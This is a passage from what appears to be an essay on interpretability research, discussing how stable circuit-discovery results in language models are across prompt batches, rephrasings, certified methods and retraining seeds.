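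The language model didn't change in this experiment, so retraining can't explain the variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates several possible causes. Its improved discovery method, CEAP, substantially reduces the variation between batches of similar prompts, which suggests that much of this variation comes from the discovery method.

When the prompts are rephrased, however, a discovery method that reports a new circuit may be right, because Wu and colleagues find that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits in the model itself. They also examine circuits that describe the model well on average but seem very unfaithful on some individual prompts. They consider these extreme scores mostly harmless because they often result from how the measure defines unfaithfulness.

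*Certified Circuits* (2026) uses the approach of certified heatmaps to seek a guarantee that the discovered circuit stays the same when the data set changes by a limited amount. Such a guarantee is useful against accidents of sampling. But if changing the data set also changes which circuit the model uses, a circuit that stays the same could leave out part of what the model does.

These studies all vary the data or the discovery method and keep the trained network fixed, so their figures don't measure stability under retraining. Measuring that would require training several copies of one language model from different seeds and applying the same discovery method to each with the same prompts. Differences between the copies would then have to be compared with the variation between prompt samples, since two circuits from a single model already differ by more than a quarter of their connections.
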